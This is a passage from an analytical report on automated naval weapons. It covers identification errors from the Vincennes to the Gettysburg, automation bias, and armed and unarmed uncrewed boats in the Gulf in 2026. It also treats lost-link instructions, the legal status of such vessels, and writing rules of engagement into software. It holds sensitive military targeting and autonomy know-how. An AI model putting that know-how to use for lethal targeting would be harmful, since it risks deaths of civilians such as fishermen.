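> If a contact is within 20 nautical miles, is flying faster than 300 knots and below 15,000 feet, is heading within 30 degrees of the ship, and has no friendly identification, engage it.

The table compares it with a typical sea-skimming missile and with Iran Air Flight 655, the airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down. The flight's figures are for the moment of launch and come from the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988).

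| Condition | Limit | Sea-skimming missile | Flight 655 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Within 20 nautical miles | Meets it on approach | 10 nautical miles |
| Speed | Above 300 knots | About 600 knots | 385 knots |
| Altitude | Below 15,000 feet | Below 100 feet | 12,950 feet |
| Heading | Within 30 degrees of the ship | Nearly straight at it | About 20 degrees off |
| Identity | Not friendly | No reply | Civilian code, which any aircraft can send |

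The airliner met every condition of this rule. It was climbing out of a coastal airport towards Dubai, and the warship happened to be near its route. A computer following the rule would have fired on it, even with perfect data and without being subject to stress.

Lowering the altitude limit to 1,000 feet would spare the airliner and still catch the missile, but a crew would need another way to handle a jet attacking from 10,000 feet. A crew could instead require that a contact be identified as hostile, not just that it lack a friendly identification. That rule would depend on how contacts come to be labeled hostile. On the *Vincennes*, the airliner's first designation was "unidentified assumed hostile", which combined what the crew knew with a guess.

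A wrong label can also block a shot that the crew wants to take. During a failed American missile-defense test, a sailor on the destroyer *John Paul Jones* accidentally marked the incoming target as friendly, and the interceptor destroyed itself in flight, according to a source familiar with the test cited in Defense News' *Sailor error led to failed US Navy ballistic missile intercept test*. In a real attack, the same mistake would have caused the ship to miss a threat.

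### Why boats are a harder target for a rule

A narrow rule works well against sea-skimming missiles because almost nothing harmless flies at 600 knots, 50 feet above the water, straight at a warship. Friendly jets near an aircraft carrier are the main exception, and they carry IFF transponders.

Altitude can't help distinguish hostile boats from harmless ones, and their speeds overlap. A rule might cover any boat within two nautical miles that is heading for the ship at more than 25 knots and has not been identified as friendly. The fishing boat off Dubai in 2012, at 28 knots, would have met those criteria. Raising the threshold to 35 knots would spare that boat but also let a slower attacker through. Small boats also have no equivalent of military IFF to rule out the harmless ones.

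An automatic trigger is also less necessary against boats than against missiles. A 40-knot boat takes 90 seconds to cover a mile, while a missile takes six. Ninety seconds is little time to work out what a boat is doing, but it's enough for a person to look at a picture and decide whether to fire.

Later versions of Phalanx have infrared and video cameras that point along the gun's line of fire. According to TWZ's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*, the cameras made the gun better at engaging surface targets and also help with visual identification. When the target is a boat, an operator uses them to find and identify it before firing. On the Navy's remotely operated 25-millimetre gun, the Mark 38 Mod 2, a sailor at a console also picks the boat and fires, while the mount compensates for the ship's roll and a laser measures the range.

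These changes improve the operator's aim more than the operator's judgment. The operator sees the boat through a narrow zoomed view, with the limits on detail described earlier, and may know less about its surroundings than a lookout on deck. The operator also cannot tell from a steady sight and a precise range whether the man at the tiller has heard a warning.

### Five identification errors

The best-documented errors with these weapons involve aircraft and, in one case, another warship. The table separates equipment faults, crew mistakes and failures between units, because each needs a different remedy.

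| Incident | Equipment | Crew | Between units |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Correct radar data, awkward displays | Misread the altitude and the IFF signal | Warnings didn't make clear which aircraft they were for |
| *Jarrett*, 1991 | Phalanx fired at decoy material | Left the gun in automatic mode | A nearby ship had released the decoys |
| *Yugiri*, 1996 | No fault in the final finding | Ordered fire too early | None reported |
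| *Hessen*, 2024 | Missiles missed | Fired at a drone it couldn't identify | Checks with allies failed |
| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | Faulty IFF and data link | Trusted the faulty picture | Little practice with the carrier group |

### The *Vincennes* and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the *Vincennes* was fighting small boats of Iran's Revolutionary Guard near the Strait of Hormuz when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The crew had seven minutes between detecting the aircraft and deciding to fire. The captain, Will Rogers, knew for about three minutes and 40 seconds that it might be a threat, and he spent most of that time watching the boats. One of the ship's two main guns had jammed with a round inside. To keep the other pointed at the boats, the ship turned hard at 30 knots, which threw books and equipment onto the floor of the control room.

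An operator briefly saw an IFF reply in a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and he announced an F-14. He had selected the airliner's track on his screen, but his IFF readout didn't follow it automatically and stayed set to the area around the airport for almost 90 seconds. Radio signals could travel unusually far in that day's weather, so the reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at the airport. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else in the control room questioned the identification.

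The second mistake was about altitude. In the last half minute before the captain's decision, another operator reported that the aircraft was descending. The ship's recordings show that it was climbing until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet, killing all 290 people aboard. The captain's chief air-defense adviser passed on the report without checking his own display, and the large screens that the captain used couldn't show altitude as it changed. One supervisor remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the aircraft fell to 33 seconds after it was hit.

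Navy medical specialists suggested *scenario fulfillment*, in which people under stress unconsciously distort new information to fit what they already believe. The belief had some basis, since intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the holiday weekend and F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas. American ships in the area had issued 150 challenges in the previous month, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. Those figures understate how common airliners were, because ships mostly challenged contacts that already seemed suspicious. More than a thousand commercial flights crossed the region each week.

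The Department of Defense inquiry found that Aegis had worked as designed and that the captain "might not have engaged" if he had relied only on the system's information. Two senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the altitude report mattered. General George Crist, the head of CENTCOM, thought it may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was probably not decisive, because the captain would have had to treat any unidentified aircraft on that course as a possible attacker.

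Crowe's view is hard to reconcile with the inquiry's finding that altitude was one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent. A captain who heard "climbing" instead of "descending" would have had good reason to wait, though only for seconds.

The inquiry was American and did not have the aircraft's flight recorder or other evidence that Iran could have supplied. The section headed "Combat Systems Doctrine" is blank in the released text, so the public doesn't know which doctrine statements were active. The captain himself, not a doctrine statement, fired the missiles.

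### Phalanx in 1991 and 1996

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the frigate USS *Jarrett* was sailing two or three miles from the battleship USS *Missouri* off Kuwait. The *Missouri* released chaff, a cloud of reflective strips that confuses a missile's radar. The *Jarrett*'s Phalanx was in automatic mode and fired a short burst at the chaff. About four rounds hit the *Missouri*, and one went through a thin outer wall and a guest cabin, but nobody was hurt.

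The Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents* says that the *Jarrett*'s gun "malfunctioned" and fired the burst during an attack in which a British destroyer shot down an Iraqi missile. TWZ's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* says that the gun fired later that day, during a false alarm. In that account, another British destroyer mistook smoke from a burning oil well for a sign of a missile launch. The *Missouri*'s chaff then drifted between the two American ships, and the *Jarrett*'s gun locked on to it.

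If the second account is right, "malfunction" is a doubtful description, since every part may have worked normally. The combination was dangerous because chaff is designed to look like a target on radar, and the crew had set the gun to fire at such targets without human approval. Tests of one gun on one ship might never have revealed the problem, because it appeared only when two ships defended themselves at once.

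On 4 June 1996, during an exercise west of Hawaii, the Phalanx gun on the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* shot down an American A-6E attack aircraft instead of the target it was towing. Both aviators ejected, and the *Yugiri*'s crew rescued them. The shootdown first looked like a machine error, but a Japanese investigation found that the gunnery officer had ordered the gun to fire before the crew had confirmed the aircraft's position. The investigation also faulted the captain for missing the mistake, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996).

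Accounts differ on how far the target was behind the aircraft, which affects how easy the mistake was to make. American officials said the distance was about 2.5 miles, while a Japanese official told Reuters that the cable was only 100 metres long. At 340 knots, the target would have been about 25 seconds behind the aircraft at the first distance and little more than half a second behind at the second. Either way, the radar could not determine which of the two the crew meant to hit, so the officer had to make that distinction by timing his order.

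### Friendly aircraft over the Red Sea

In late February 2024 the German frigate *Hessen*, newly arrived in the Red Sea on an EU mission, detected a drone it couldn't identify. The crew tried to check with allied forces, but a German defense spokesman said communication "didn't work". The frigate fired two long-range missiles at the drone, which turned out to be an American MQ-9 Reaper. Task & Purpose's *German warship accidentally fires at U.S. drone over Red Sea* (2024) cites a Der Spiegel report that both missiles missed because of technical problems.

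The Maritime Executive's *German Navy Tried to Shoot Down an American Drone* points out that the EU mission operated outside the American-led mission's command and communications structure. The head of the German navy nevertheless called the engagement "textbook", according to DW's *Red Sea crisis* (2024). He may have been right about the crew's actions after it decided the drone was a threat. But if a crew can follow its procedures correctly and still shoot at an ally's drone, the procedures need a better way to identify whose drone it is. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the frigate fired automatically.

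The best-documented recent case took place in the Red Sea on 22 December 2024, when the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* was responsible for the air defense of the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* and its escorts. Hours after the group's first strikes on Yemen, and after a wave of Houthi drones and missiles, the cruiser fired at two American F/A-18 fighters returning to land. The first missile destroyed one jet moments after its crew ejected, and the second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the cruiser had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

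Much of the equipment that should have identified the jets was unreliable. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the IFF system had failed repeatedly, and the sailors on watch didn't know it wasn't working. Link 16, the data link ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had also been dropping out. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and the radar plane overhead was also having problems.

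The crew of the cruiser *Gettysburg* believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. They tagged two friendly jets as "unknown" and then mistook the first for an anti-ship missile. The ship had been able to operate with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and its crew had taken no part in planning that day's strikes. For almost five minutes after somebody radioed "Stop shooting at us", the battle watch captain, who could have ordered a halt, gave no order to hold or cease fire.

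The investigation put most of the blame on the cruiser's captain, whose decision it called "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available. It also criticized the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the error to poor training, backup and cohesion and does not mention the equipment. The Navy replaced the captain, but that would not have fixed the equipment problems. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships "across the board", and another said the service had spent more than $55 million since the incident on correcting Aegis deficiencies.

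A built-in safeguard may have failed for the same reason. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, on an unofficial naval blog, says that Aegis automatically sends an IFF challenge before any missile shot and will not fire at a confirmed friend. If that is correct, the safeguard works only when the IFF does, because a fault in the ship's receiver and an enemy's silence would both appear as "no reply".

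### Stress and trust in the machine

Supporters of automation can cite the *Vincennes*, where the radar had the altitude right but people under fire got it wrong, and argue that panic and expectations don't affect a computer's readings. The opposing concern is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept what a machine displays without checking it, or to overlook a danger because the machine gives no alert. The *Gettysburg* is a stronger example of this bias than the *Vincennes*.

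People made some of the errors on both the *Vincennes* and the *Gettysburg*, so neither case shows how the automated systems perform alone. The *Vincennes* crew trusted each other too much. The air-defense adviser said he had "no reason to doubt" colleagues he knew to be reliable, even though the correct altitude was on his console. General Crist wrote that once an operator had entered "F-14" into the system, that label became an "authoritative identification", so the computer made one person's mistake look official. On the *Gettysburg*, the human errors included the belief that everybody had landed.

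A simple calculation shows when a human check helps. Consider only harmless contacts. Let *e* be the share that the software wrongly treats as hostile, *c* the share of those errors that the crew catches, and *w* the share of correct labels that the crew wrongly overturns. After the crew's check, the share treated as hostile is

$$E = e(1-c) + (1-e)w$$

The first term represents the software's errors that the crew doesn't catch, and the second represents the errors that the crew adds. The numbers below are invented.

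| Who decides | *e* | *c* | *w* | Harmless contacts treated as hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 2% | – | – | 2.0% |
| Crew with time to check independently | 2% | 90% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Crew that trusts the display | 2% | 20% | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| Crew that misreads it under stress | 2% | 50% | 3% | 3.9% |

The third row resembles the case of the *Gettysburg*, and the fourth resembles that of the *Vincennes*. A person who approves nearly everything the software recommends adds little protection, and overruling it in a panic can be worse than having no human check. The same crew may move from one row to another within an hour. The inquiries did not report these rates, so a navy would have to measure them in drills that include equipment faults and harmless contacts as well as attacks.

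The argument for removing the person also depends on *e* staying low. Software that calculates altitude correctly can still follow a bad rule, as in the invented doctrine statement, or rely on a broken IFF set. For small boats, *e* is probably much higher than for missiles. Reifschneider's motion checks flagged about 12% of harmless recreational boats, an error rate that removing human stress would not reduce.

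Automation seems most useful here when it detects mistakes but has no authority to fire. Software could warn the captain when the radar shows a contact climbing but the crew reports it descending. In 1988, Crowe recommended something similar, a display that would mark an aircraft as ascending or descending. With a warning that the IFF had stopped working, the crew of the *Gettysburg* would have known that "unknown" might mean "friendly". Such warnings can delay a necessary shot, so the captain needs to be able to override them. If there were too many, the crew would learn to ignore them.

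A comparable display for the boat approaching the destroyer in the Gulf of Oman would give the reasons behind the label. It could show that satellite jamming has made AIS positions unreliable, that the bow is only seven pixels wide in the camera image, and that the word "hostile" came from an operator rather than a sensor.

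## What uncrewed boats decide for themselves, and how they are protected

A sailor on a destroyer can switch off a weapon that has picked the wrong target, but the people responsible for an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) may be a hundred miles away and can correct its mistakes only while a radio or satellite link is working. This limit matters more if the boat fires weapons by itself than if it only steers itself, because a steering mistake is usually easier to correct.

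### Four separate functions

*Navigation* means following a route and keeping clear of other vessels. *Detection and reporting* means finding contacts and sending data about them to people elsewhere. *Choice of target* means deciding which vessel or place to attack, and *release* means firing the weapon. If the boat itself carries the explosives, its final run at the target is the release.

Software can perform one of these functions and leave the rest to people, so the word "autonomous" in a press release may mean only that the boat steers itself. A boat that steers itself to a pier that planners chose isn't an autonomous weapon system under the US definition, because people selected the target.

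The US Navy's best-known USVs in the region are Saildrones, wind-powered surveillance boats made by the American company Saildrone. Naval Today's *US Navy's USV hit in Strait of Hormuz, Iran reports* (2026) describes the Voyager model as ten metres long, with room for radar and cameras, and able to work for up to 100 days between service stops. CENTCOM's spokesman, Tim Hawkins, told Toropin that a Saildrone can operate by itself. People still decide where it goes. In 2022, two Saildrone Explorers were unarmed and "loitering in an assigned patrol area", according to U.S. Naval Forces Central Command's *U.S. Navy Statement on Iranian Incident in Red Sea* (2022).

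The Corsair, built by the American company Saronic, is faster and can carry a heavier load. It is 24 feet long, reaches 35 knots and carries 1,000 pounds over more than 1,000 nautical miles. *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US* (Barrett, 2026) quotes Saronic as saying that its "embedded AI stack" makes it easy to add sensors and autonomy software, but the statement does not cover which decisions the Navy lets the boat make.

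Much less is public about the larger vessel that left with the aircraft carrier *Theodore Roosevelt* and its escorts on 8 October 2026. The acting Navy secretary, Hung Cao, called the vessel a medium-sized USV and said, "Imagine having more guns out there." His remark suggests that it is armed but doesn't establish this. *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Navy spokespeople didn't answer when asked which model it was. It could be Sea Hunter or Seahawk, two prototypes that joined the fleet for real missions this year.

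| Function | Saildrone | Corsair | Vessel with the *Theodore Roosevelt* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Can operate by itself in an area that people assign | Can run autonomy software, human role not stated | Undisclosed model |
| Detection and reporting | Radar and cameras collect data, software helps sort it | Surveillance is one of its missions, human role not stated | Undisclosed model |
| Choice of target | None on the unarmed Explorers of 2022 | Not stated for the July 2026 strike | Undisclosed model |
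| Release of a weapon | None on the unarmed Explorers of 2022 | Not stated for the July 2026 strike | Undisclosed model |

"Not stated" means the information is missing from the announcements and news reports about these boats. A manual or contract may well describe how work is divided between software and people, so the gaps aren't evidence about which of them chooses targets.

### Watching for unusual traffic

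The US Fifth Fleet, based in Bahrain, set up Task Force 59 in September 2021 for surveillance with uncrewed craft. According to S&P Global (2023), the task force's boats collect data on shipping, artificial intelligence programs process it, and hubs in Bahrain and Jordan handle the results. General Michael Kurilla, then head of CENTCOM, said the boats helped to "identify normal and abnormal vessels of interest". He compared them to scouts that allow the Navy to use its crewed ships more efficiently.

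In this arrangement, a patrol ship can go and look at a boat that the software flags. Anomaly detection suits this use because a false alarm just wastes a trip. But if the software flags 200 boats a day and patrols can inspect only 40, someone has to choose which 40, and the other 160 go unchecked.

Coverage is limited too. The plan in 2023 was for 100 boats, 20 American and 80 from partner countries, to watch some 5,000 miles around the Arabian Peninsula. If they were spread evenly, there would be one boat for every 50 miles. A radar antenna five metres above the water has a line of sight to a one-metre-high skiff out to about seven nautical miles in each direction, so each boat's radar would cover roughly a third of its stretch at any moment. Task Force 59 can improve on this by concentrating its boats where traffic is heaviest. In 2024 the Navy added a unit, Task Group 59.1, to work on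 deploying them, and Barrett describes an operation in which a handful of USVs left Aqaba, Jordan, to observe the "pattern of life" in the Red Sea. Records from such operations could show what fishermen without AIS normally do, which most traffic histories leave out.

It is hard to tell how well the flagging works. Hawkins said in 2023 that American and partner forces had seized more than 15,000 illegal weapons and $1 billion of drugs since January 2021, with help from Task Force 59. But that period began eight months before the task force existed, and he also credited other security partnerships. It would be useful to compare the share of flagged vessels that turned out to be doing something wrong with the share among vessels that patrols stopped for other reasons.

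### A rescue and a strike in 2026

Task Force 59 began using Corsairs in the region in late March 2026. At about 1:30 a.m. on 9 June, a US Army Apache helicopter went down off Oman. A Corsair picked up the helicopter's two crew members and took them to shore, and the rescue was over within about two hours. The Maritime Executive's *USV Rescues Two U.S. Army Helicopter Pilots Who Were Shot Down* calls it the first known rescue at sea by an uncrewed vessel and attributes the helicopter's loss to Iranian fire, while Barrett describes only a crash. The rescue shows that a Corsair can be useful at night in dangerous waters, but neither account specifies how much of the trip an operator steered.

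On 12 July, three Corsairs struck a submarine and ship maintenance facility at the Bandar Abbas naval base. CENTCOM called this the first time American forces had used sea drones in combat, and the Pentagon released video of the boats hitting the base. Barrett doesn't say who chose the facility or whether an operator controlled the final run.

Even a fully automated attack on that facility would provide little evidence about whether a Corsair could judge a moving boat. Planners can study a naval base for weeks, confirm what it is from satellite pictures, and give the USV its coordinates, so the USV only has to get there. To judge a moving boat, the USV would have to work out whether it is a fishing boat, whether its crew has heard a warning, and whether it is about to turn away.

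Suppose instead that the target is a suspected minelayer 20 nautical miles away. A Corsair at 35 knots needs 34 minutes to get there. In that time a boat doing 15 knots can move up to 8.6 nautical miles in any direction, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 230 square nautical miles. Either people have to keep tracking the minelayer and updating its position, or the Corsair's software has to pick it out from any other boats in the circle. Small images, unfamiliar boats and disguises again make the software's task difficult.

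A civilian boat could still have crossed the Corsairs' path or tied up near the maintenance facility, a problem that attacks on moving targets share. A person or software would then have needed to notice the boat and call off the run. The video of three hits can't show whether the Corsairs were able to do that, because a civilian boat may never have come near.

### When communications fail

Jamming, damage or a faulty antenna can cut the link between a USV and its operators. The boat then needs instructions set in advance. Neither Barrett nor The Maritime Executive describes the instructions the Corsairs carried, but there are four basic options.

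| Instruction | Where it works well | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Open water, a short failure | The boat drifts into traffic or an enemy tows it away |
| Return | A clear route and a reliable position | A false satellite position sends it the wrong way |
| Continue | Routine surveillance | Nobody can answer a radio call or correct a bad course |
| Act under earlier orders | A fixed military target | The situation has changed, or commanders have canceled the attack |

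A boat can lose its communications link without losing its position, though jamming may cause both. If it still has an accurate position, it can follow its old route home. But a boat receiving counterfeit satellite signals may steer into Iranian waters without detecting the error, unless it checks its position against the coastline on radar or against its own speed and heading.

An enemy can also exploit the instruction. If a USV stops whenever it loses its link, the Guard can jam the link and collect the stationary boat. If it always goes home by the same route, the Guard knows where to wait. Designers can make this harder by combining the options. For example, the boat could wait for ten minutes at a random nearby point and then leave by one of several routes.

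Weapons need a stricter rule, because permission to attack can go out of date. Ten minutes after operators approve a strike on a minelayer, its crew may have surrendered, a fishing boat may have come alongside, or a truce may have begun. On the *Gettysburg*, an order to stop firing was slow to come even with working radios, and a USV that had lost its link could not have received it. It seems best for a USV to abandon an attack on a moving vessel when communications fail, although this lets an enemy with a good jammer prevent the attack. Continuing an attack on a fixed military site is easier to justify, since the target will probably be the same ten minutes later, but operators still lose the chance to stop it to protect people nearby.

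### Iran's seizures in 2022

An uncrewed boat has nobody aboard to stop another ship from towing it away. At around 11 p.m. on 29 August 2022, the US Navy saw the *Shahid Baziar*, a support ship of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, towing a Saildrone Explorer through international waters in the Gulf. According to U.S. Naval Forces Central Command's *U.S. Navy Foils Iranian Attempt to Capture Unmanned Vessel in Arabian Gulf* (2022), the patrol ship *Thunderbolt* went to the scene and a helicopter took off from Bahrain. American forces told the Iranian ship by radio that the drone was US government property, Defense One reported in *Iranian Navy Tries To Steal US Unmanned Vessel At Sea* (2022). About four hours later the *Shahid Baziar* let go of the tow line and left, and the Navy's statement doesn't mention any shots.

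On 1 September the *Jamaran*, a frigate of Iran's regular navy, lifted two Saildrones out of the Red Sea at about 2 p.m. The US Navy intercepted the frigate, which returned the Saildrones at about 8 a.m. the next day.

Iran gave several reasons for taking the Saildrones. International Crisis Group quotes Iran's navy as saying it had found the craft "abandoned" and acted to prevent accidents and possible terrorism. The Maritime Executive's *Iran Seizes and Later Releases Two U.S. Navy Unmanned Surface Vessels* adds an Iranian claim that the frigate had repeatedly asked the Americans to redirect the boats and got no response. If so, its crew knew whose boats they were, which makes it hard to believe the boats were "abandoned" in the usual sense. The Americans, who owned the boats, said they were at least four nautical miles from the nearest shipping lane. If that is right, the danger to traffic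 also looks small.

Two days later, Iran's chief of staff turned the safety argument into a warning to the US Navy, saying that Iranian vessels would not tolerate such craft in their routes and would do the same again.

### Two boats and a Saildrone in September 2026

Four years later, American drones were operating close to Iran during a war. In early September 2026, CENTCOM released sea-level footage of a burning tanker, the *Kylo*, near the Iranian coast. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Central Command Reveals Drone-Boat Presence Inside Iranian Waters* inferred that a US sea drone had filmed it from within metres of the hull. On 8 September Iran captured an American underwater drone, which CENTCOM said had malfunctioned. The Guard then claimed to have hit a Saildrone at the entrance to the Strait of Hormuz. A US official quoted in *US refutes claims that Iran captured Saildrone USV* (Barrett,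 2026) denied it and said every Saildrone was accounted for.

On the night of 14 September, two boats came under attack off Iran's southern coast. The first public account came from the Iranian news agency Mehr, whose report was relayed in Xinhua's *2 fishing boats targeted in drone attack off Iran's southern coast* (2026). A deputy governor of Hormozgan province said that a drone attack near Kargan and Larak Island had left several fishermen missing. Rescuers were searching for them.

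The next day Hawkins said that "Iranian small boats" had tried to seize a US surface drone and failed after CENTCOM "forcefully responded". Toropin identifies the drone as a Saildrone. *U.S. destroys two Iranian boats attempting to seize U.S. Navy drone* (Mark, 2026) reposts a summary of reporting by the news site Axios, in which a US official said an American drone had fired two missiles at the boats.

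The accounts agree on the date, the number of boats, the general area and the use of a drone to attack the boats, so they very probably describe the same event. We can't say that about the two reports from 29 November. The accounts differ on who was in the boats. The summary of the Axios report attributes the attempted seizure to the Guard, but Hawkins's quoted words refer only to Iranian boats.

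Both sides could be partly right. Fishermen sometimes tow in valuable or puzzling things they find afloat, as those near the Bab el-Mandeb did with the drifting blue boat that turned out to hold explosives. A fisherman who put a rope on a quiet, empty Saildrone would be trying to take possession of it, as Hawkins described, even if he didn't work for the Guard. The Guard could also have hired fishermen or borrowed their boats. Video from the missile-firing drone might show uniforms, weapons or nets, and the Saildrone's cameras may have recorded the men's faces. CENTCOM doesn't appear to have released either recording, and there seems to have been no further public news of the missing men. The Straits Times' *Iranian official says US attacked fishing boats off Qeshm Island* (2026) reported that Iranian officials made a similar allegation about fishing boats off Qeshm on 31 October.

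None of these reports mentions a warning to the two boats. Less than a week earlier, CENTCOM had said that American forces told the crews of five Iranian tankers to abandon ship before striking the vessels. The reports may have left out a warning, and CENTCOM could easily clarify whether there was one.

### Is a USV a ship or a warship?

The legal status of the Saildrone affects what Iran was allowed to do to it. Fletcher, Lesse and colleagues (2025), in *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*, explain that the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea uses the words "ship" and "vessel" interchangeably and defines neither. The international collision rules define a vessel as any watercraft "used or capable of being used as a means of transportation on water", which does not require a crew.

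The United States treats USVs as ships in at least some circumstances, accepting in its 2022 handbook for naval commanders that they can operate independently as ships. Britain registered 23 uncrewed craft as vessels in 2021, and a Canadian court decided in 2002 that a craft with nobody aboard could be a vessel. Fletcher and colleagues think there isn't yet enough agreement among countries to make this a rule of customary international law, which binds states without a treaty.

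An uncrewed boat that counts as a ship has duties as well as rights. Every vessel must keep a proper look-out "by sight and hearing", which a remote operator with cameras and microphones might be able to do. The United States also holds that uncrewed ships still have a duty to help people in distress. Some countries disagree, arguing that an uncrewed boat usually can't help. The Corsair's rescue in June weakens that argument for boats large enough to carry people, but a small surveillance craft may be able to do little more than report a position.

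*Warship* is a narrower category, because the UN convention requires a warship to belong to a state's armed forces, carry its markings, have a commissioned officer in command and be "manned" by a crew under military discipline. It is a stretch to say that operators man a Saildrone that has been sailing itself for weeks, although supporters of warship status for USVs can argue that an officer at a console in Bahrain commands the boat and that the operators are its crew. Warship status matters because the law of naval warfare traditionally gives only warships the right to stop and capture merchant ships.

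A USV can have legal protection without being a warship. The US claims *sovereign immunity*, meaning freedom from interference by other states, for any state-owned ship on non-commercial government service. If the Saildrones Iran seized in 2022 were ships, it had no right to take them in peacetime. But the Joint Intermediate Force Capabilities Office (2023), which works on non-lethal weapons for the US military, wrote that such seizures exposed an "ambiguous legal environment" that adversaries could exploit.

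In an armed conflict, sovereign immunity doesn't protect a military vessel from the enemy. A Saildrone that watches the strait for the US Navy contributes to military action, so Iran could lawfully capture or sink it. American forces could likewise attack the Guard's boats without waiting for them to touch a drone. If the two boats of 14 September belonged to the Guard, the strike needs no justification based on the Saildrone, but if they were fishing boats, its justification depends almost entirely on the attempted seizure.

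### What force can protect an empty boat?

The best argument for using force to protect a USV is that people depend on it. A surveillance boat that detects an attacker 20 miles out may give a destroyer's crew minutes they wouldn't otherwise have, and the crew loses that time if Iran can take these boats freely. Deterrence is another reason to use force. Iran took hold of three Saildrones within four days in 2022 and faced no visible consequences, and it was still going after American drones in 2026.

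Captured equipment can also help Iran's own designers, as the analyst Farzin Nadimi said about the underwater drone. This applies less to Saildrones, whose technology the US military has long described as commercially available and not sensitive. The risk of capture is a much stronger reason to protect a Corsair carrying explosives, because whoever seized it might be able to use the payload against a ship.

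On the other hand, nobody dies when a Saildrone is lost. That is a large part of the reason for sending one, so killing people to get it back gives up some of the benefit. In 2022 the Navy recovered all three boats within a day, apparently without firing. A missile would also almost certainly kill people, while the harm from losing one surveillance boat is indirect and may never occur.

The earlier calculation of firing thresholds shows how much the missing crew changes. With a crewed ship at stake, a missed attack might be 20 times as bad as killing harmless fishermen, and the threshold for firing was about 5%. If losing an empty boat is only a tenth as bad as killing those fishermen, the threshold becomes

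$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.1} \approx 91\%$$

So someone who accepted the 5% threshold for a destroyer should still want near certainty before firing to protect a drone. Even a 91% threshold is too permissive, because the formula counts a death as a harm only when the victim was harmless. Under the formula, killing ten men to save a cheap boat would be justified as long as they really meant to steal it. In peacetime, preventing the theft of an unarmed surveillance boat is almost never worth a life.

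During a war, commanders may fire on Guard boats for other reasons, so the question is mostly about boats they can't identify. Handling a drone is some evidence that a boat works for the Guard, but the blue boat near the Bab el-Mandeb shows why it isn't conclusive. A fisherman who tows away military equipment may be breaching the conditions of his protection, but even then the law allows an attack on his boat only as a last resort.

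### More time to wait, fewer ways to warn

A theft also takes longer than a suicide attack. Suppose a fishing boat tows a Saildrone at five knots towards a harbor ten miles away. In the two hours that takes, a patrol ship doing 30 knots could arrive from 60 miles away, and a helicopter could arrive much sooner. Meanwhile, operators could watch through the Saildrone's cameras, erase its data or disable its motor. Iran's small craft could threaten a patrol ship so close to shore, but commanders can choose to lose the drone rather than take that risk, while a destroyer captain with an explosive boat six minutes away has no similar choice.

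Warning people away is harder without a crew. The *Shahid Baziar* was a naval ship with a radio and trained officers, and an American ship was near enough to call it. A man in an open boat may have no radio, and at night he may not know that a drone armed with missiles is overhead. Nobody on the Saildrone can shout or wave him off. A loudspeaker playing a recorded message in Persian and Arabic would help, as would a bright light and a painted notice that the Saildrone is military property.

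With that equipment, a USV could also go out in place of a crew to look at a suspicious boat, one of the most dangerous jobs in the earlier cases. An uncrewed boat could have gone alongside the dhow that exploded near the *Firebolt*, played a message and sent back pictures, and the Navy would have lost only equipment. The operators would still need a working link to ask their own questions or see how the skipper reacted.

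## Writing rules of engagement into software

Once an uncrewed boat loses contact with its operators, it can only follow the instructions already in its software. Commanders write rules of engagement for people, who can ask what an order means or notice that it doesn't fit the situation. For an uncrewed boat, a programmer has to settle these questions before it sails.

### Translating one order

Take the order "Warn the boat, then fire if it continues and shows hostile intent." *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) divides this kind of translation into two steps. *Codification* puts the sentence into logical form, and *concretization* gives each term a meaning that a computer can check. A codified version of the order could be

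$$\text{MayFire}(t) \iff W(t-30)\wedge \mathbf{G}_{[t-30,\,t]}\,C \wedge H(t)\wedge \neg E(t)$$

Here *W*(*t* − 30) means that the warnings were complete 30 seconds ago, *C* that the boat is still approaching, *H* that it shows hostile intent, and *E* that an exception applies. The symbol **G** means "at every moment in this interval", so the boat must have kept approaching for the whole 30 seconds. The order does not specify 30 seconds, but the programmer needs a number to implement the word "then".

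The table concretizes the rest. All the thresholds are invented.

| Part of the order | Possible machine version | Measurement or judgment |
|---|---|---|
| "the boat" | A small contact within two nautical miles | Range is measurable, type depends on the camera |
| "Warn" | Two radio calls and a searchlight signal, all within range | Sending is measurable, whether anyone understood is a judgment |
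| "continues" | Closing rate above 15 knots, after subtracting the ship's own motion | Measurement |
| "shows hostile intent" | A weapon pointed at the ship, or a course that follows two of its turns | The signs are measurable, the intent is a judgment |
| "fire" | The least destructive weapon likely to stop the boat | Judgment of proportionality |
| Unstated: only if necessary | The ship can't get clear by turning or speeding up | Mostly judgment |
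| Unstated: exceptions | The boat has turned away, signaled distress or has a net in the water | Partly measurable |
| Unstated: default | Hold fire and alert an officer | The commander's choice |

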